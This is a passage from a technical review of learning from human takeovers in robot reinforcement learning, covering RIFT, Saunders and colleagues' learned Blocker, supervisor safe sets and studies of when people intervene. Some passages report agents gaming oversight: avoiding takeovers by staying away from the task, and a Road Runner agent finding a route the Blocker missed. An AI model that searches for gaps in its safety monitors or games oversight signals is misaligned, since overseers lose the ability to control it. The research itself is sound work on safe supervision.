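Pronovost and colleagues take the missing information from the prior policy π₀, which is the policy the agent had before it trained on takeovers. Someone may have built it by imitating demonstrations, by training in a simulator or by hand. It is imperfect, or nobody would need to supervise it, but it usually reflects a lot about the job. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises both takeovers and departures from this policy. It maximises the expected value of

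sum over steps t of γᵗ · (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π, π₀ in state sₜ))

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones:

KL(π, π₀) = sum over a of π(a|s) · ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s))

It is 0 if the two policies agree. The weight ω determines how much a departure costs compared with a takeover.

The algorithm alternates between supervised runs and training. During a run, the agent acts until the task ends or the supervisor presses the stop button, and the steps get the same rewards as in RLIF. After enough runs, the agent trains with residual Q-learning, an existing method for adding a new reward to a policy whose original reward is unknown. The engineer can repeat the cycle until takeovers are rare enough.

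Residual Q-learning treats the prior policy as if it were already the best policy for some reward, with an entropy bonus included. The logarithm of π₀ is one such reward, so the method can work with the prior policy's probabilities and never has to find out what the original reward was. It learns a value *Q* for the takeover penalties and for any later departures from the prior policy, and then sets

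π(a|s) proportional to π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/ω)

An action that leads to takeovers has a negative *Q*, so the agent becomes less likely to choose it. Actions with equal *Q* keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

Suppose the arm's prior policy chooses A, B, C, D and E with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Before any training, it earns an average of

0.40 × 10 + 0.30 × 9 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.8

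and the supervisor who stops C and D takes over in a quarter of the runs. As ω approaches 0, RIFT removes those two options and divides the other probabilities by 0.75, their sum. A then has a probability of 0.533, B 0.400 and E 0.067, for an average of 8.93. With a larger ω, the arm keeps some of the behaviour she stops. If ω is 1, for instance, the weight of C falls from 0.15 to 0.15 × e⁻¹ = 0.055 before rescaling.

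| Policy | Takeover rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 0.250 | 7.80 |
| RIFT, ω = 10 | 0.232 | 7.88 |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 0.109 | 8.44 |
| RIFT, ω = 0.1 | below 0.001 | 8.93 |
| Uniform choice among A, B and E | 0 | 6.33 |

Without the prior policy, training the arm to avoid takeovers thus makes it perform worse than before training, even though it no longer triggers any. RIFT does better because the prior policy already preferred A and B to E, which the arm could not have learned from the takeovers.

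### What the prior policy can and can't guarantee

Pronovost and colleagues prove that, for any ω above 0, the optimal RIFT policy has a lower takeover rate than the prior policy, unless the prior policy's rate was already as low as possible. This does not guarantee a higher task reward. Suppose the prior policy had been poor, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40 for A through E, which earns 3.55 on average. Removing C and D would leave A and B at 0.10 each and E at 0.80, and lower the average to 1.9. The arm, which made the fast, close pass in many of its runs, would mostly stand still. The uniform choice would do much better here, averaging 6.33.

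Another of their results gives a condition for moving the agent's policy closer to the expert's, as measured by the KL divergence between them in the states the expert visits. To a first approximation, a small takeover penalty reduces this divergence if the agent's runs cause more takeovers than the expert's own runs would. This mild condition helps explain why even crude supervision can be useful. But moving closer to the expert does not guarantee a higher reward either. With the poor prior policy, the probability of A rises from 0.05 to 0.10, which brings the arm closer to an expert who always chooses A, but its average value falls by almost half.

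RIFT's loss in task reward is also bounded. If, for every allowed action, the log of the prior policy's probability is within ε of the true reward, then in the limit of small ω RIFT's policy loses at most 2ε plus the log of the number of actions, compared with the best policy in the allowed set. The bound is loose. For the good prior policy in the glass example, it permits a loss of about 9.5 points, even after shifting the true rewards by the best-fitting constant, but the actual loss is 10 − 8.93 = 1.07. The prior policy helped the arm by ranking the allowed options correctly, which it can do even when its log probabilities are far from the true rewards.

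The prior policy must also give every action a nonzero probability. RIFT multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that starts at 0 stays at 0 however good it is.

### Landing, walking and running in simulation

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF, which they treated as the same objective with ω set to 0. A policy trained on the true reward acted as the supervisor and pressed the stop button whenever the value gap exceeded a threshold. They made the prior policies by cloning demonstrations from that policy, with varying success. The tasks were landing a spacecraft and controlling a two-legged walker and a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah.

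The landing experiments used thresholds of 5, 3 and 1, with lower thresholds giving more informative takeovers. RLIF did well only when takeovers were highly informative, while RIFT improved on the prior policy more consistently. In the baseline runs for the tests of delayed and noisy takeovers, RIFT landed successfully 99 per cent of the time and RLIF 62 or 66 per cent. RIFT's advantage was largest when the threshold was lenient and the prior policy was good, as the theory predicts.

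In the clearest demonstration, Pronovost and colleagues replaced the value gap with simple physical rules. They plotted the expert's landings and had the supervisor stop the craft only in conditions the expert never entered, such as descending too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid these stops. RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, so the supervisor had no reason to intervene, and its behaviour varied widely between training runs. RIFT learned to land, but it still crashed in some runs when the rules used only the craft's horizontal position, because neither the takeovers nor the imperfect prior policy had fully taught it to avoid crashing.

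In another test, the takeover rules covered parts of the expert's own way of landing, so copying the expert would have led to takeovers. The RIFT agent descended more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after the first failed. The pull towards the prior policy therefore kept the agent trying to land without making it follow a particular descent.

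RIFT also outperformed RLIF on the walker and the running robot across the thresholds tested. In recordings of the running robot, the RLIF agent bounced up and down and made slow progress, while the RIFT agent ran faster and more efficiently. The RLIF agent's behavior is close to what one would expect from the zero-reward result, since the takeover penalty does not reward forward progress.

Performance was close to its best for values of ω spanning one or two orders of magnitude, and the best value was smaller when takeovers were more informative. In theory, ω can be arbitrarily small, but very small values would require much more data because training would have to estimate tiny differences in reward.

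How the training code handles a stop mattered more. If the code tells the algorithm that the run ended there, the agent loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. When Pronovost and colleagues did this on the landing task, the agent learned to put avoiding takeovers above everything else, even with the takeover penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore treat a stop as a break in the recording and include the estimated value of the next state in the update.

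### When the prior policy adds nothing

RIFT can only help if the prior policy contains information that the takeovers lack. A uniform prior policy contains no such information, and using one reduces the objective to avoiding takeovers with an entropy bonus.

Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior policy from scratch on the takeover penalty alone, with an entropy bonus. It succeeded at the task nearly half the time, but further training with RIFT made no meaningful difference. Its preferences among the allowed actions came only from the entropy bonus, so they gave RIFT no information about the task beyond what the takeovers provided. In the first version of the paper, a prior policy for the landing task that succeeded about 50 per cent of the time led to a large improvement. A prior policy's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help RIFT, and an engineer should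 ask what it was trained on.

The main experiments favoured RIFT in this respect, because the prior policies were copies of the expert who later supervised them and so were always directed at the right task. A company that trained its robot in an inaccurate simulator could not assume that its prior policy was directed at the right task.

All the supervisors were simulated. Pronovost and colleagues argue that simulation suits a test of their theory because nobody can precisely control when a person will intervene. Simulation is reasonable for checking the geometry, but it doesn't show how informative people's takeovers are or how often a real prior policy supplies the information they lack.

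*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) applies a related idea to a real robot hand whose human operator marks takeovers with a pedal. Its method, WHIRL, freezes a policy learned from demonstrations and trains only a correction that is added to each action. WHIRL limits this correction to a few coordinated movements of the hand's 16 joints, because random changes to individual joints mostly spoil the grasps the frozen policy has learned. The frozen policy thus restricts both what the robot tries during training and which behaviours it favours among those that avoid takeovers.

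## When takeovers teach a safety constraint

A supervisor who stops only the close pass and the collision, and lets the arm stand still, gives it little guidance about its job. She may still teach it a lot about safety. To turn her takeovers into a safety constraint, a learner has to assume that she acts on danger and never on poor task performance. If *R* is the reward for the current task, the assumption is

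P(takeover | s, a, R) = P(takeover | s, a) for every R

In other words, she would stop the same actions in the same situations if the arm had a different job.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They expect her to tolerate actions that are merely suboptimal. For example, she would let a car that is still learning drive slowly, but not hit a pedestrian.

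The supervisor with a tolerance of 3.5 breaks this assumption. She also took over when the arm stayed put, because staying put was 10 points worse than the best option. A learner that treated all her takeovers as signs of danger would learn that standing still is dangerous, and the arm would lose its simplest way to stay safe.

### A ban and a steep penalty

Even when the supervisor takes over only because of danger, her takeovers are consistent with both a ban and a penalty, as were the demonstrations of Yue and colleagues. Suppose she always stops C and D and never stops A, B or E. One learner bans the strip beside the shelf, while another subtracts 15 points from any option that enters it. Both rules apply only to the options she stopped, and both arms choose A in the original job.

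Then an urgent order comes in, and speed is suddenly worth a lot.

| Option | Original job | With penalty | Urgent job | With penalty | With ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful pass | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B, careful but slow pass | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C, fast and close pass | 6 | −9 | 30 | 15 | off limits |
| D, hits the shelf | 2 | −13 | 8 | −7 | off limits |
| E, stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

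The arm with the penalty now takes the close pass, because 15 beats 12. The arm with the ban still chooses A. In general, a penalty works like a ban only if

penalty > (best value inside the region) − (best value outside it)

The right side is −4 in the original job and 18 in the urgent one. The engineer could not have known from the old log that 15 would be too small.

Algorithms often enforce a constraint with a penalty too, but they recalculate its size for each job. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A cost *c*(*s*, *a*) marks unsafe behaviour, and δ is the total cost allowed. The agent trains on the reward *R* − λ*c*. If its cost exceeds δ, the algorithm raises λ and trains again. With a cost of 1 for entering the strip and δ at 0, λ can stay at 0 in the original job but must exceed 18 in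 the urgent one. The learner therefore carries over only *c*, which marks the dangerous region, and the penalty for entering that region can change. Kim and colleagues note that without this rescaling, ordinary reward learning on pooled data from several tasks isn't enough.

A penalty sometimes describes the supervisor better than a ban does. For example, she might accept a close pass if it earned 30 points. To find out, someone would have to watch her supervise a job in which a close pass earns extra points.

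### The learned blocker

Saunders and colleagues trained a program to imitate a human overseer's decisions to block actions. At each step, the overseer sees the screen of an Atari game and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, she sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The researchers then used the screens, proposed actions and blocking decisions to train an image classifier called the Blocker, which scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. They chose the threshold to avoid missing any catastrophe, even though this meant blocking some harmless actions. After this phase, the Blocker permanently takes over from the human.

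The method needs an overseer who can act before the agent does, so the researchers slowed the games down. They also picked catastrophes that a single action at the last moment could prevent. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents in phases of about four and a half hours.

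Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate dropped from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still fell short of the goal.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. In this game, an agent can die at the right moment to repeat the first level and score more points there. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to move along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker had presumably been trained on too few frames like that. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An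 agent that gets more reward by breaking any learned constraint will search, by trial and error, for the places where the classifier is wrong.

Saunders and colleagues also tested a second agent, which received a large penalty for each catastrophe but was never blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so by the inequality above it should have worked like a ban. But the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. After the agent had avoided the forbidden zone for a while, further training eroded what it had learned about the zone, and it had to enter the zone again to relearn it.

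The researchers' evidence was how often a blocked agent tried to enter the zone. A normally trained agent tried 0.012 times per episode. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower the rate, which was 0.079, but the attempts stopped when the researchers also switched off further learning. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be made large enough because the training algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1.

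The Pong Blocker also worked for agents that weren't used to train it, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A safety constraint should work across agents in this way, though this one was very simple.

Even so, it took a lot of watching. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

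For Pong this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The middle number was small because a new agent often enters the zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, that number rose to about 100,000, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching.

The scheduler in *UniIntervene++* also automates interventions, but it is trained mainly on task reward, so it doesn't learn what a human would forbid.

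### The supervisor's own safe set

The Blocker learns which situations look dangerous, but not why. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the supervisor imagines how a robot would move if it tried to avoid an obstacle, and takes over when she thinks it will soon be unable to avoid it. She may be wrong about how the robot moves, and if she thinks it turns more slowly than it does, she will take over earlier than she needs to.

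The method gives each state *x* a safety value *V*(*x*), for example how close the robot would come to the obstacle if it began its best evasive manoeuvre now. Her safe set contains the states where this value, computed with her idea of the dynamics, is at least a margin μ:

safe set = {x : V(x) ≥ μ}

The method takes as input the states where the human took over. Her judgement is noisy, so the values at those states should be normally distributed around the margin μ. For each candidate model of the dynamics, the method computes these values and uses their mean as μ. It then keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood, which here is the one whose values have the smallest spread.

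Suppose three takeovers have values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 if the robot turns sluggishly, and 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 if it turns as it really does. The variances are 0.007 and 0.24, so the method infers that she thinks the robot is sluggish and wants a margin of 1.0. The output is a boundary at which the robot starts to turn away. One weakness is that a candidate whose values hardly vary anywhere would also have a low variance, without explaining her decisions. The candidates in the study differed only in how fast the robot could turn, which probably kept this problem small.

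In the study, people first steered a simulated vehicle for a minute, then watched it drive towards obstacles and chose when to intervene. Afterwards they supervised teams of robots that each failed to detect an obstacle 20 per cent of the time. The supervisor had to remove any obstacle a robot had missed. A takeover was needless if the robots near the obstacle had detected it. The teams used three safe sets. The middle column below shows how many takeovers from the first part happened inside each set, where a robot would not yet have turned away.

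| Safe set | Recorded takeovers inside it | Needless takeovers per trial |
|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 397 of 440 | 12.54 |
| Learned from the supervisor | 220 of 440 | 7.31 |
| True dynamics, obstacles doubled in size | 115 of 440 | 4.68 |

The learned set significantly reduced needless takeovers compared with the true dynamics. From the recorded takeovers, McPherson and colleagues predicted that 55 per cent of the original number would remain, and they observed 58 per cent. But keeping farther from every obstacle did at least as well, and people didn't significantly prefer either version. The analysis included 11 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit from fitting the set to each person.

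The robots that used the true dynamics were already safe around every obstacle they detected. The learned boundary therefore marks where the supervisor gets nervous, and obeying it requires less of her attention but doesn't prevent any crashes with detected obstacles. Although formally a constraint, the boundary copies her tolerance. It generalises better than most copies of a supervisor's tolerance because a robot can compute the same kind of boundary around an obstacle it has never encountered.

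### Learning from stops alone

In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) build a probabilistic model of how a supervisor produces stop-feedback. They then apply Bayesian inference to the observed stops to form beliefs about which states are dangerous, and the agent uses these beliefs to avoid those states.

In a made-up example, the learner starts by giving the strip beside the shelf and a wet patch on the counter a 20 per cent chance each of being dangerous. It assumes that the supervisor stops 90 per cent of runs that enter a dangerous place and 5 per cent of the others. When she stops a run that crossed both, the probability for each rises to 51 per cent, and the learner can't tell which one she objected to. The arm then crosses only the wet patch, and she doesn't stop it. The probability for the wet patch falls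 to 10 per cent, and the probability for the strip rises to 76 per cent, even though the arm didn't go near the strip again.

The agent of Poletti and colleagues inferred the constraints effectively in a simulated test environment. For her thesis on the same method, *Learning constraints from human stop-feedbacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Poletti (2022) collected feedback from 100 volunteers to check how well the model matched people. A poster on the work, *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), describes the fit between human stops and the model as reasonably good. That is encouraging, but the overall fit could still hide differences in when individual people stop a robot.

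### Safety labels on whole stretches

A takeover condemns a stretch of behaviour without identifying the moment that went wrong. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, face the same difficulty with a different kind of feedback. Their evaluator looks at recorded runs between rounds of training, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The method gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the result. With enough data, the estimated probability that a state is safe approaches

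(appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances)

and the learner assigns a cost of 1 to anything below one half. If a harmless state appears 30 times in unsafe segments and 20 times in safe ones, it gets 0.4 and becomes forbidden. Shorter segments reduce this error, but they make more work for the evaluator.

The learned cost errs on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy that satisfies the learned cost constraint also satisfies the true one, provided the feedback covers every state. The proof assumes that unsafe states appear only in unsafe segments. The guarantee would be less reliable with takeovers, because a good supervisor acts before the robot reaches the dangerous state, so that state may never appear in the log.

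In seven of 11 simulated tasks, the method reached at least about 80 per cent of the performance of an agent that knew the true cost. The learned cost also transferred to a robot with a different body, which earned somewhat less reward than with the true cost but was similarly safe. A script supplied all the labels using the true cost, and it labelled every step in the driving tasks and those with small obstacles. People's labels would be noisier, and people would have much less patience for the work. Low and Kumar (2025) continue this work in *TRACES*, which learns an unknown definition of safety from sparse feedback on whole runs.

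### Using only the direction of a correction

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn a constraint from the direction of corrections, such as "left" or "up", and ignore their size. Their robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first action. Each plan has to satisfy the constraint, which combines several features with unknown weights.

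Each correction yields two conditions on the weights. On average, the correction must improve the robot's plan according to a measure that combines the task with safety and counts safety more heavily near the boundary. The plan must also still be safe when the correction comes, because a correction can't help after a crash. Each condition rules out some of the possible weights. The robot picks a set of weights near the middle of those that remain, so every correction removes a substantial share of them. This limits how many corrections the robot needs, as long as the true weights were among the candidates at the start.

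Expert Intervention Learning labels the last steps before a takeover as bad. Xie and colleagues treat all motion before an emergency stop as safe, and the stop itself doesn't change the constraint. Given the same recording, the two methods would label the last steps before the human intervened in opposite ways, because the first method's labels reflect whether the robot should have been in that situation, while the second's reflect whether it had already violated the constraint.

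Fifteen people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3 per cent of trials in both simulations, averaging about 16 corrections per success. With a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded 84 per cent of the time and needed about seven corrections per success.

The drone's learned constraint matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept climbing and people mostly corrected it near the top. The constraint was therefore specific to flying through this gate to high targets, and Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if a target is below the gate.

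### Why demonstrations forbid too much

Learning constraints from demonstrations has a similar problem, but the error usually goes the other way. These methods forbid behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert avoided. Kim and colleagues explain why this tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Many training algorithms favour some random behaviour, so the learner occasionally tries every option. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert then bans every option the expert never took. If the expert always carries the glass by the careful pass A, the learner can't tell that B is merely slow while D breaks things.

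Data from several tasks can correct this. If another task rewards slowness, the expert chooses B, and if a third requires the arm to hold still while someone fills the glass, she chooses E. Only C and D might still be unsafe. The urgent order makes the evidence against C much stronger, because the expert gives up 18 points to avoid it.

Kim and colleagues' method takes demonstrations and the known reward for each task. It alternates between training the best policy for every task under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint that best separates all these policies from the experts. It outputs one cost function for all the tasks.

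In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved through a maze with walls it could pass through for a penalty. With data from only one task, the constraint-learning method inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them afterwards didn't work either. When the method used data from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls.

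Identifying a constraint exactly is much more demanding. The constraint is a flat cut through the polytope of visitation distributions, and the learner needs enough expert policies on that cut to determine its angle. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, so ten states with five actions each would need 50. Each expert must also have been able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint. They consider this too demanding for practice and prove a weaker result. If new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, training on enough tasks makes the learned constraint approximately safe on average, though not necessarily in each task.

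### What untouched steps add

Takeovers have an advantage over demonstrations here because a clumsy agent tries actions that an expert never would. If the arm tries all five options in a single job and the supervisor doesn't take over on A, B or E, the learner gets the same list of permitted options that took demonstrations of three jobs to learn. A step without a takeover can therefore provide information that would otherwise require demonstrations of another task.

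This depends on the assumption that the supervisor acts only on danger. If she stops a run based on reward instead, the stop indicates only how the shortened run compares with the complete one, much as in the model of Jeon and colleagues. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such stops leave more rewards possible than direct comparisons between different runs do. By the same logic, letting a run finish would only reverse the comparison. If she acts only on danger, each step she leaves alone is labeled safe, and the learner can apply that label in any other run or job that includes the step.

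Labeling a step "permitted" because nobody took over can be a mistake. The step may be harmless in itself but leave the robot with no way to avoid a collision, and the supervisor may notice only a moment later. McPherson and colleagues' safe set handles this in principle, since it is defined by whether the robot can still escape. But they fit it only to the points where people took over, without using the untouched steps, which could show that a proposed boundary is too strict.

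Untouched steps also provide no information about places the agent doesn't visit. The drone didn't fly at the bottom of the gate, so its supervisors could neither correct it nor approve of its flying there. As training goes on, the agent visits fewer doubtful places, so the log grows but adds little information about new ones. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore widely and run into many catastrophes early, while the human is still there to block them. An engineer who wants a constraint that still holds when the job changes could combine this with Kim and colleagues' approach and vary the job during supervision, including some jobs in which violating the constraint would earn more reward.

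## What recorded takeovers show about supervisors

In most experiments so far, the supervisor was a program that took over by a rule the researchers chose. Studies of people have produced mixed results. Korkmaz and Bıyık found that MILE's noisy-rational model predicted when people took over. Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded from their own recordings that people react to stalled progress rather than to the value of the robot's current action.

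### Eight people watching a robot learn

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people familiar with operating robots remotely to supervise a simulated arm on three pick-and-place tasks. The participants watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse while the arm was still learning. The 24 training sessions produced about 2,000 runs and 200,000 recorded steps, and participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

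To judge the arm's actions, the researchers trained a reference policy and a critic (a network that estimates values) for each task. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state *n* steps from completion is worth about 0.99ⁿ.

The value of the arm's action divided by that of the best action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other steps. Progress differed much more. Progress is V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ), the rise in the value of the arm's situation over the last *k* steps. This value tended to level off or fall before takeovers, and every participant's takeovers followed lower progress than their other steps did.

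The first result partly follows from how short the steps are. An arm 50 steps from completion is in a state worth 0.605. If it stands still for one step, it loses 1 per cent of that value, so a completely stuck arm has a ratio of 0.99 at every step, compared with 1 for a perfect arm. After nine steps, the stuck arm is still in a state worth 0.605, while the perfect one has reached 0.662. The glass example avoids this problem because each option covers a whole pass, so its value gap includes everything the arm loses on the way.

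Progress and value gaps are in fact closely related. If the only reward comes at the end and every action has one certain outcome, then

V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ) = V\*(sₜ) · (1/γ − 1) − gap(sₜ, aₜ)/γ

The first term on the right is the progress a perfect action would make, and the second is what the actual action loses. When progress stalls over several steps, small value gaps have therefore accumulated. The recordings are evidence against the assumption that supervisors judge each action separately, but they are compatible with supervisors keeping a running total. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that a supervisor keeps such a total and takes over when the accumulated error exceeds a limit, which is low for a focused expert and higher for a distracted one.

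### The progress-based model

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a takeover model with two probabilities:

P(takeover) = α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

Of the values searched, a window *k* of 9 steps and a threshold δ of −0.158 best predicted people's takeovers, with α at 0.599 and β at 0.377. These settings were the same for all tasks and participants.

The table compares this model with two alternatives on held-out recordings. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

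| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at people's actual takeover rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Value of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Progress over nine steps | 0.175 | 0.606 |

Predictions based on progress were twice as precise as chance, but more than four fifths of the takeovers they predicted did not happen. Predictions based on the value of the current action also did somewhat better than chance. The comparison may favour the progress model, because the paper describes both the test data and the data used to choose that model's parameters as held-out, without saying that they were different recordings.

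The fitted threshold doesn't quite match the idea of stalled progress. An arm that has stood still for nine steps has a progress of 0, which is above −0.158, so the model treats it like an arm that is doing well. An arm in a state worth 0.80, about 22 steps from completion, crosses the threshold only if that value drops below 0.642, which is more than 44 steps from completion. That sounds more like dropping the object than getting stuck. Even for an arm above the threshold, β implies a takeover rate more than four times the 8.4 per cent in the held-out recordings.

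### Ranking algorithms with simulated people

The model's main purpose is to replace people in simulations that compare learning algorithms. To check whether it could, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six algorithms on two of the tasks, for a total of 48 training sessions. They ranked the algorithms by final success rate and compared this order with the orders that simulated supervisors produced, using Spearman's rank correlation:

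ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and *n* is the number of algorithms. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.94. The progress-based supervisor reproduced the human order exactly (ρ = 1). A supervisor who reacted to the current action made HG-DAgger look better than it did with people, and random takeovers favoured a method that simply adds corrections to the data for reinforcement learning.

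A random order would match perfectly only once in 720 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but the test is small. Two of the six algorithms were versions of Q-OIL, and two others failed to learn in the time allowed, so the order within each pair may depend on small differences. The match supports using the model to choose between algorithms, which it could do without correctly explaining why people take over.

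### Other explanations for the pattern

The participants' instructions may have contributed to the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues introduced the participants to a protocol and describe them as taking over when they judged that the arm was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the protocol gave those criteria, the recordings partly show people following instructions.

Instructions can greatly affect when a supervisor takes over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) instructs its operator in writing to control the robot fully for the first three to five runs. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator should leave it alone until time runs out. A threshold model applied to such a log would treat the worst behaviour as acceptable.

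Reaction time could also produce a drop in value before takeovers. If a supervisor objects to a single bad action but needs several steps to reach the mouse, the log will show an ordinary action at the takeover and a fall in value just before it. A sharp fall, like the one the fitted threshold requires, fits this explanation at least as well as it fits gradual stagnation. Checking the value of each action several steps before the takeover would help distinguish the two.

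All these measurements also depend on the trained critic. Its estimates are probably least reliable in the unusual positions a robot reaches when it is performing badly, and people tend to take over in those same positions.

### MILE's ten users

Korkmaz and Bıyık recruited ten people to supervise their real robot arm on the same block-and-hole task. In one experiment, each person supervised five runs. In another, each person supervised five rounds of two runs, and the arm trained after each round. The researchers gave no instructions on how often to take over, which removes one doubt about the other study. Takeover rates were around 30 to 40 per cent.

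MILE, which uses a probit model of takeovers, predicted them better than a rule that always guessed "no takeover" and better than a neural network that learned from the earlier rounds. Takeovers were common enough that the fixed guess was right only 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The network had little data, since a person had completed at most eight runs before the last round, whereas MILE started with a pretrained policy and mental model. MILE's advantage may come from the pretraining, the probit model or both.

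Even clearly outperforming these alternatives would not show that the value gap causes takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured values with a critic that learned from the task reward and never saw the takeovers. MILE has no such independent measurement. Its "values" are log-probabilities from a policy trained partly to predict takeovers, so they can reflect anything that makes takeovers more likely. If people take over out of impatience whenever the arm hovers above the hole, MILE can fit those takeovers by assigning a large value gap to that position. Its networks also receive the three previous steps, which can show that the arm has hardly moved.

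Suppose the arm with the glass hesitates repeatedly and loses 0.5 points each time. A supervisor who adds up these losses will reach her tolerance of 3.5 after seven hesitations and take over at the eighth, although it is no worse than the first. If a model treats each hesitation separately, the takeover rate is one in eight. With a noise width of 2, the model would fit this rate with a gap of 1.2 instead of 0.5. It could still correctly predict more takeovers when the arm hesitates than when it moves smoothly, but it would be wrong about the reason and the size of the loss.

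The two findings are therefore compatible. MILE's model can be a useful predictor even if people judge a longer stretch of behaviour. Korkmaz and Bıyık themselves note that it doesn't fully capture how people think over time, such as when they let a robot fail in a recoverable way before stepping in.

### Evidence from other supervisors

The study of 120 people by Wang and colleagues also suggests that people take earlier behaviour into account. A model that used several features of the arm's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than a Boltzmann model based on how good the motion was, particularly when the data included late corrections. This arm wasn't learning, so the result doesn't depend on the training set-up of the other two studies. But a model with more features has more ways to fit the data, and the comparison doesn't show that stalled progress in particular prompted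 the corrections.

People's own explanations support a similar conclusion. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices who supervised an exploring robot relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to progress. One participant gave the robot some time to solve the problem before stepping in. In *When Bayesians take over*, a study of parents deciding whether to help a struggling child, the decision depends partly on how likely the parent thinks the child is to succeed. A parent can form that belief from a series of attempts, without finding fault with the latest one.

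For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Their best predictor, a language model trained on these logs, was right at 85.3 per cent of the test steps, as often as a rule that always predicts no takeover. The test contained 251 steps and about 37 takeovers. The published rates imply that the model predicted about 16 takeovers and was right about half of them, so its roughly eight false alarms lowered its accuracy as much as its eight hits raised it. The model was still more useful than the fixed rule, which finds no takeovers. Comparing a model's accuracy with that of such a rule can therefore hide the model's strengths as well as exaggerate them.

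Guo and colleagues also found that a language model without this training predicted takeovers more accurately when it could see the person's earlier actions (81.4 per cent, up from 76.3). This supports including history, but that history covered the person's actions, not the agent's progress. Users did mention a stuck or looping agent as a reason to step in, along with wrong actions and unmet preferences. The gain in accuracy may simply reflect that some people take over more than others. One group in the study hardly ever took over and another did so frequently, which is a reason to doubt any model that fits one set of parameters to everyone.

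### Q-OIL: corrections as suggestions

Teegavarapu and colleagues also examined what people did after taking over. They estimated how many steps the task would still need after a person's action and divided that by the number needed after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for full demonstrations. The ratio is very sensitive near the end of a task. Losing four steps raises it to 3 when the goal is two steps away, but only to 1.08 when the goal is 50 steps away. But other measurements also indicate that the corrections were poor. In 30.1 per cent of the stretches under human control, the arm ended up farther from completing the task. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the arm's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases.

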